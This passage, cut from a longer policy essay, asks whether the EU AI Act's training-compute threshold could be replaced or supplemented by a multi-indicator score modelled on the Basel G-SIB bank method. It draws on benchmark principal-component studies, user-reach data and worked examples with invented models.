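| Reach, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Probably weak |
| Number of registered end users | Probably weak |

Annex XIII lists criteria but gives no weights or formula for combining them into a score, and its only cut-off is for business users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's reasoning, calls for "an overall assessment" of the criteria. Two officials could therefore study the same model and reach different conclusions, whereas anyone with the Basel data can reproduce a bank's score.

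The same recital says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Researchers can test at least part of that.

### Three criteria tied by arithmetic

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. The training program then calculates how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more.

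Erben and colleagues check the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third, so these three criteria contain only two pieces of information. They would also look strongly related in a statistical analysis even if developers chose the other two independently. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

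*log(compute) = log(6) + log(parameters) + log(tokens)*

If parameters and tokens are unrelated but vary equally on this scale, compute has a correlation of 1 ÷ √2, or 0.71, with each of them. The first principal component of the three would then account for 67% of their variation, and the second for the rest. That 67% would result only from calculating compute by multiplying parameters by tokens.

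The cost of training also rises with compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, although that cost falls every year as chips improve.

Parameters and compute can still rank models differently. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It is larger than Llama 3.1 405B, but training it took less than a tenth of the compute. The formula also doesn't include the quality of the training data.

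Compute itself is also uncertain. A developer can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the training program used them. Across 23 models, this method and the formula differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Definitions also differ. Recital 111 counts compute spent generating artificial training data, while Erben and colleagues would leave it out if other models could reuse the data.

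### Do benchmark scores share one factor?

Benchmarks are standard tests of what a model can do, such as answering science questions or writing programs. Researchers have applied principal component analysis to models' scores on these tests, as the Cleveland Fed did to bank indicators.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, used about 100 publicly available models and found that the first three principal components accounted for 97% of the variation in benchmark scores.

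Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) applied the method for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for 25%.

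They describe the work as a proof of concept with many known failures, and some of the scores can't be right. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% in mathematics, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o scores 48%. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks third from last because it kept reaching its length limit before answering.

These errors make the benchmarks look less alike than they are. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and the two Llama 2 models, which have some of the least believable scores, raises the first component's share from 69% to about 78%, close to the figures for banks.

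The choice of benchmarks also makes little difference to the ranking. The four have nearly equal weights in the first component, from 23% to 26%. When Hobbhahn and colleagues dropped any one benchmark, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau (another measure of rank correlation) of at least 0.91 with the original. With only two benchmarks left, tau was between 0.80 and 0.88.

However, the four benchmarks cover only knowledge, reasoning and short programming problems. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed adding two that cover longer software and machine-learning tasks, but didn't include them in the analysis. They note that earlier studies found one to three main factors, and that the results depend on which models and benchmarks researchers include.

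The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a single ability level and each benchmark a difficulty level. It is useful for following progress over time, but it assumes that one main factor explains the scores, so it can't show whether one number is enough.

### Is that factor compute?

Even if benchmark scores share one factor, that factor may not be compute. Scores could rise together because newer models have better training data, better methods, more compute or all three. The same problem came up with banks, where the common factor could be called "interconnectedness" as reasonably as "size".

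Ruan and colleagues found that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family of models, meaning models of different sizes that one developer builds in a similar way. But some families get much more capability than others from the same compute.

The Joint Research Centre data show the same pattern. The table combines benchmark scores from Hobbhahn and colleagues, parameter and token counts published by the developers, and compute estimates from the formula. Higher scores are better, and the average for the 33 models is about zero.

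| Model | Parameters in use, billion | Tokens, trillion | Training compute, 10^24 FLOP | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 15.6 | 38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 73 | 18 | 7.9 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 15 | 6.3 | -0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 | 18 | 0.8 | -0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 15 | 0.7 | -1.80 |

Models trained with more compute score higher within the Llama and Qwen families, but the order often reverses between families. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on all four benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B nearly matched Llama 3.1 70B with about an eighth of the compute. The rank correlation between compute and score is 0.6, though six models are too few for a precise estimate.

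A threshold based on benchmarks would also select different models from one based on compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o's score of 0.99 as an example of a cut-off. Of these six models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B would count as having high-impact capabilities under that cut-off, but Llama 3.1 405B, the only one the compute rule selects, would not. A different cut-off or cleaner data could change this result.

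Compute still looks like an excellent predictor in samples that cover a very wide range. Erben and colleagues show a clear trend across 231 language models, with models that used more compute better at predicting the next token. Developers measure this by loss, where lower is better.

A wide range makes any predictor look better, as it did when a line based on bank size fitted small and giant banks together. Suppose that capability depends on the logarithm of compute plus the efficiency of the developer's methods, and that models typically differ in efficiency by a factor of three, or half an order of magnitude. The share of variation in capability that compute accounts for is then:

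*variance of log compute ÷ (variance of log compute + variance of log efficiency)*

If compute has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the share is 4 ÷ 4.25, or 94%. Among leading models, compute might have a standard deviation of only 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of two), which makes the share 0.09 ÷ 0.34, or 26%. Compute can therefore be a very reliable way to tell a leading model from a tiny one, but a poor guide to which of two leading models is more capable.

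### Why the link is loosening

One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The post suggests that overall progress, including gains that don't show up in loss, may be closer to 4.5-fold a year, which would lower the figure to about 5 × 10^23.

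Training compute can rank models incorrectly because developers use different methods and models from different years are on the market together. If every developer adopted these improvements at the same time, compute would still rank new models correctly, and only the threshold would go out of date.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Most training compute has gone into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages improve particular skills, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems. DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute on these stages, and Erben and colleagues say the gain in reasoning was disproportionately large.

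OpenAI's models seem to show the same shift. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, a ranking by training compute puts GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the later and generally more capable model.

A small model can also learn from the output of a larger one, a technique related to distillation. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after training on high-quality artificial data. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original training. The small model benefits from the larger model's compute, which doesn't count towards its own total. Such gains can be narrow, and small models still seem worse at reasoning across many subjects.

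Models also use compute after training. A reasoning model can write out many steps before it answers, or try several answers and choose the best. This can greatly improve its results without adding to its training compute.

Progress has sped up since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth adds 6 points a year, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, compute would have to grow roughly thirtyfold a year to add 14 points on its own.

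Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that several changes happened at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute at the point of use, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the speed-up. One of the four measures it examined, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of work. The speed-up may therefore depend partly on which skills developers choose to train.

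There is still a good argument for using compute as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) called it the most suitable metric available because it correlates with capabilities and risks, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, which reached a similar conclusion while accepting that the link with capabilities had weakened. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can run a benchmark on the model until it exists. Developers can also deliberately make a model do badly on a benchmark.

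Erben and colleagues also think that a model needs enough pre-training for the later techniques to work well. Low compute is therefore some evidence that a model is not among the most capable, even if high compute is weaker evidence of high capability than it used to be. However, the minimum compute needed keeps falling, while the EU threshold has not changed.

### Guessing and other kinds of reliability

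Annex XIII doesn't mention reliability. An AI score could include it, but some measures of it would add little. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many benchmarks meant to measure safety correlate strongly with both general capability and training compute, so a better result on one may show only that the model is more capable.

A model's tendency to guess may be different. If a test of factual knowledge lets a model say that it doesn't know, researchers can count how often it guesses instead. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on half of the remaining 40 and gets 20 wrong, while the other guesses on a tenth of them and gets four wrong. A score based only on correct answers would be the same for both.

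Whether a model admits ignorance probably depends partly on what its developer rewarded during training, so two models with the same training compute could behave very differently. To test this, researchers would need a set of models with reliable compute figures and data on how often each one guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

### The number of users

Reach is probably the criterion most separate from compute. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of people who use a model directly, and argues that a widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. If the model is slightly biased on a political question, for example, each conversation may have almost no effect, but millions of them could shift public opinion. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause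 a catastrophe, but they expect that some of these milder harms are already happening.

We might expect reach and compute to be related, because people want to use good models and obscure models are usually trained with little compute. But smaller models are cheaper to run, so a developer may offer one to far more people than it offers its largest model. Training compute is also fixed once training ends, while the number of users can change every month.

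Most of the data needed to test this don't exist. Röttger and colleagues found very little public information on how many people use each model, and even less for the EU alone. Surveys don't solve the problem, because people who use ChatGPT often don't know which model is answering them. Download counts and web searches measure popularity rather than use, and there are no download counts for models that developers keep private.

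Röttger and colleagues propose that the larger companies offering models to the public report monthly users for each model, whether people reach it through a website, an app or other software. Some people would be counted twice, but the figures would still be much better than any now available. Röttger and colleagues expect a few models to have many millions of users and most to have very few, and suggest treating reach as a risk factor only for models that reach millions of people. The Act's presumption of high reach starts at 10,000 business users, but one business can give many customers access to a model, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

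## Would a multi-indicator AI score say more than a compute threshold?

A score that combined training compute with benchmark results and user numbers could capture risks that compute alone misses. But the Basel formula would be a poor way to combine them, because its average mostly reflects whichever indicator is most unequal across models, which is probably the number of users.

### The Basel formula applied to four models

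The four models in this table are invented. Each indicator has a weight of one-third, and a model's score on an indicator is 10,000 times its share of the total, as it is for banks.

| Invented model | Training compute, 10^24 FLOP | Benchmark, % correct | Users, million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 80 | 900 | 6,148 |
| B | 20 | 75 | 50 | 1,930 |
| C | 5 | 70 | 20 | 1,141 |
| D | 5 | 45 | 5 | 781 |

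Model A has 62.5% of the compute, 29.6% of the benchmark points and 92.3% of the users. Its indicator scores are therefore 6,250, 2,963 and 9,231, which average 6,148.

Users contribute 60% of the variance in scores, compute 35% and the benchmark 5%, by the same calculation that gave complexity 26% for banks. A straight line based on compute still accounts for 97% of the variation, which makes the score look redundant, but compute predicts the score this well only because model A happens to lead in users too.

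If A and B swap users, B scores higher than A, with 4,836 points to 3,242, even though B has less than half of A's compute. Compute now accounts for only 32% of the variation.

The benchmark has little effect on the overall score because results can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart the models can be. The highest benchmark result among the four models is 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 10 times for compute and 180 times for users. If D's benchmark result doubled to 90%, the highest of the four, its overall score would rise from 781 to only 1,178, still far below B's 1,798.

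### Standardized and logged inputs

Benoit and colleagues proposed standardizing the categories in the bank score so that each has the same spread. The second row of the next table shows the four models' scores with this change. The third row shows their scores when compute and users are first converted to logarithms, so that each tenfold increase counts the same, and all three indicators are then standardized. Zero is the average score in both rows.

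| Inputs | A | B | C | D | A and B after swapping users | Variation explained by log compute, before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares (Basel) | 6,148 | 1,930 | 1,141 | 781 | 3,242 and 4,836 | 82%, 59% |
| Standardized | 1.43 | 0.02 | -0.41 | -1.04 | 0.68 and 0.76 | 87%, 79% |
| Logged, then standardized | 1.30 | 0.36 | -0.40 | -1.26 | 0.79 and 0.86 | 89%, 77% |

Standardizing raises the benchmark's contribution to the variance from 5% to 30%. B still leads after the swap, but only just.

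Statistics can't settle which row is best, because the choice depends on how harm grows with the number of users. If a biased model does twice as much harm when twice as many people use it, taking logarithms understates the difference in harm between a model with 900 million users and one with 50 million. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the hundred-millionth user probably adds much less risk than the first thousand did.

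The percentages in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look, because chance alone produces some R². With *n* models, two unrelated lists of numbers have an average R² of 1 ÷ (*n* − 1), which is 33% for four models and 5% for 21.

### The closest published proposal

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to score AI models with the Basel formula. The closest is the benchmark score by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which leaves out compute and users.

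They suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a cheap test of general knowledge, would need no further tests. The 65% cutoff is illustrative. The next stage covers science and mathematics, and only models that pass it would take the expensive tests of longer programming tasks.

In their data, the first stage would excuse 19 of the 33 models. Their example cut-off is GPT-4o's score, and none of the nine models that score at least that high would be excused. But one of the 19 is DeepSeek-R1, a strong model whose recorded scores are far too low. A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have missed it too, since its training took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

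### Tests to run before adopting a score

A regulator should first check how much of the variation in scores log compute explains, using at least about 20 models. It should repeat the check on models with similar compute, because a wide range of values makes any predictor look better. It should also calculate how much each indicator contributes to the variance in scores, since in the invented example the fit alone would not have shown the influence of users.

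The regulator can next check whether the score changes any designations by comparing the top models by score with the same number of top models by compute. If it designates two of the four invented models, both lists contain A and B, before and after the swap. The changes in the scores would matter only if the rules were stricter for the top model. If C instead had A's 900 million users and A had C's 20 million, C would replace B on the score list.

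Models near the cut-off need a check of their own. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors to their benchmark results, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the new ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.97 with the original. That sounds reassuring. But their published weights imply that such errors shift a typical model's score by

*0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.13*

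One version of Mistral Large scores 0.05 below GPT-4o. If the cut-off stays fixed, it has about a one-in-three chance of ending up above it. Qwen2.5 72B, which scores 0.12 above GPT-4o, has about a one-in-five chance of dropping below the cut-off.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recalculated their weights after removing ten of the 33 models at random, and the ranking hardly changed (tau was 0.99). Even with only three models left, tau was 0.81. The weights therefore don't depend much on which models are in the sample, but their stability over time is harder to test because all the data come from one moment.

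They recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, and dropping a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. A regulator could score the same models before and after a revision and count how many cross the cut-off only because the benchmarks or the cut-off changed.

### Alternatives to an average

One alternative is to score models only on what compute doesn't explain, as Passmore and von Hafften did with bank size. Among the four invented models, the benchmark result rises by about 24 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted line predicts 58% for both C and D. C gets 70%, so it appears much more capable than its compute suggests, while D is 13 points below the line.

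This is a good way to find small models that deserve a closer look. It would be perverse as a score on its own, because model A, the most capable of the four, is slightly below the line. The line also shifts as training methods improve, so many new models would look exceptional compared with old ones.

Separate triggers avoid this problem. A model would qualify if it used a lot of compute, did very well on benchmarks, or had very many users, so low values on some indicators could not average away a high value on another. Heim and Koessler point to a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

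The AI Act already allows something similar to a multi-indicator score, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that compute alone creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model trained on biological sequences, even though it took only 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold. The argument rests partly on the unusual kind of data that ESM3 takes in and produces. An average of several indicators would probably give such a model a low score, since a specialist tool for biologists has few users as well as little compute.

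Adding triggers can increase the number of regulated models. If three unrelated triggers each apply to 10% of models, 27% of models will meet at least one (1 − 0.9³). If all three always apply to the same models, the total stays at 10%. So if the indicators turn out to follow compute, the extra triggers do little harm beyond the cost of collecting the data.

The user trigger is hard to set when nobody knows how many people use each model. Röttger and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report these numbers for several months before regulators choose a threshold.

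A third approach uses compute only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler propose using high compute to bring models to the regulator's attention, then capability tests to decide which safeguards they need. This approach can miss a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, because nobody would test it. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, model C would not be tested, although its benchmark result is only five points below model B's.

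Using separate triggers with a filter looks better than averaging the indicators. Compute can flag models before training. User numbers and benchmarks that are inexpensive to run can later catch some of the models that compute misses.

### The case for compute alone

Heim and Koessler ranked eleven possible measures by judgment. These are their ratings for the three used here:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading | Known before training? |
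|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |

Compute's main advantage is that a developer can know before training that a model will cross the threshold, and so can protect it against theft from the start. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. Companies that rent out computing power can also confirm how much a developer used without seeing the developer's data or model design.

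A badly placed threshold may also do little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if developers only have to register their models, the result is a little unnecessary paperwork for some companies. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

That is a strong argument for registration, but the AI Act also places costlier duties on developers of models above the threshold. The same paper acknowledges that rules restricting how companies release a model would require carefully weighing costs and benefits.

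### The case against it

In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with more risk, but each relationship is loose. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8³, or 0.51, and compute would explain about a quarter of the variation in risk. They reply to Hooker that a crude measure is good enough for a first filter, provided that something better decides what happens next.

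Developers can also build a very capable model while staying below a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four routes identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller, already trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold.

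In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected such improvements to be limited and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. That expectation looks less reliable now that OpenAI has apparently trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Compute spent on answering, known as inference compute, is the hardest of these to regulate. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that it could raise a model below the threshold to the level of models above it. However, a model as capable as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute. Adding inference compute to the threshold would also make the rule depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the threshold rules it examined places an obligation on inference.

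Defenders have mostly tried to repair the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concedes that compute identifies dangerous models imperfectly, but supports using it because it is easy to use, and recommends ways to close the loopholes.

It is less clear whether the threshold should go up or down. Better training methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. They also let smaller developers build models that regulators once expected only from the largest companies, and Heim and Koessler note that the burden on those developers is a reason to raise it. Leaving it unchanged also has a drawback, because many models would come to exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10^26.

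A threshold could move automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) drops compute from its definition of frontier AI. The definition covers systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hooker's objections are strongest against using compute alone to set a developer's obligations, and much weaker against using it to choose which models a regulator examines first.

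### Where the comparison with banks fails

The Basel sample has about 75 banks, so the average bank scores about 133, close to the cut-off of 130. The same method would give an average score of 2,500 in a sample of four AI models and 61 in a sample of 165. A regulator would have to fix the number of models in the sample for a cut-off to be meaningful.

A multi-indicator score would also need a rule for what counts as one model, because a model, unlike a bank, can be copied. Suppose the developer of model A releases a second version with the same compute and benchmark result, and half of A's users move to it. Each version then scores 3,582, down from 6,148 for the original, though the risk hasn't changed.

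Bank scores also take effect slowly. BNP Paribas's higher requirement takes effect in January 2028 but is based on figures from the end of 2025. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest training runs will use 16 times as much compute after a two-year delay.

Another drawback of share-based scores for AI is that no score would change if every model became ten times better at helping someone design a virus. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has a related weakness. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that the definition, read on its own, would cover a leading model even if near-perfect safeguards made it harmless. The paper argues that a model must also pose an actual systemic risk to qualify.

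The G-SIB score estimates the harm a bank's failure would cause, but an AI model can cause harm while working as designed, if its user intends it. Only some AI risks, such as an outage of a model that thousands of companies rely on, resemble a bank failure. For those, the best indicator might be how easily customers could switch to another model.

Finally, AI has no equivalent of ΔCoVaR, which estimates a bank's contribution to systemic risk from market data. The Basel Committee chose indicators over quantitative models of systemic risk partly because those models were at a very early stage, but researchers could still use market data to test the score afterwards. Investors price companies rather than individual AI models, and even a developer's share price might barely move if an attacker used its model to shut down a hospital, because the hospital and its patients would bear most of the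 loss.

Regulators could count reported incidents instead, but a model with more users will tend to have more incidents, just as a bank with a higher market value has a higher dollar ΔCoVaR. A score that depends mostly on user numbers would then correlate well with the incident count, even if it did not measure how dangerous each model is.
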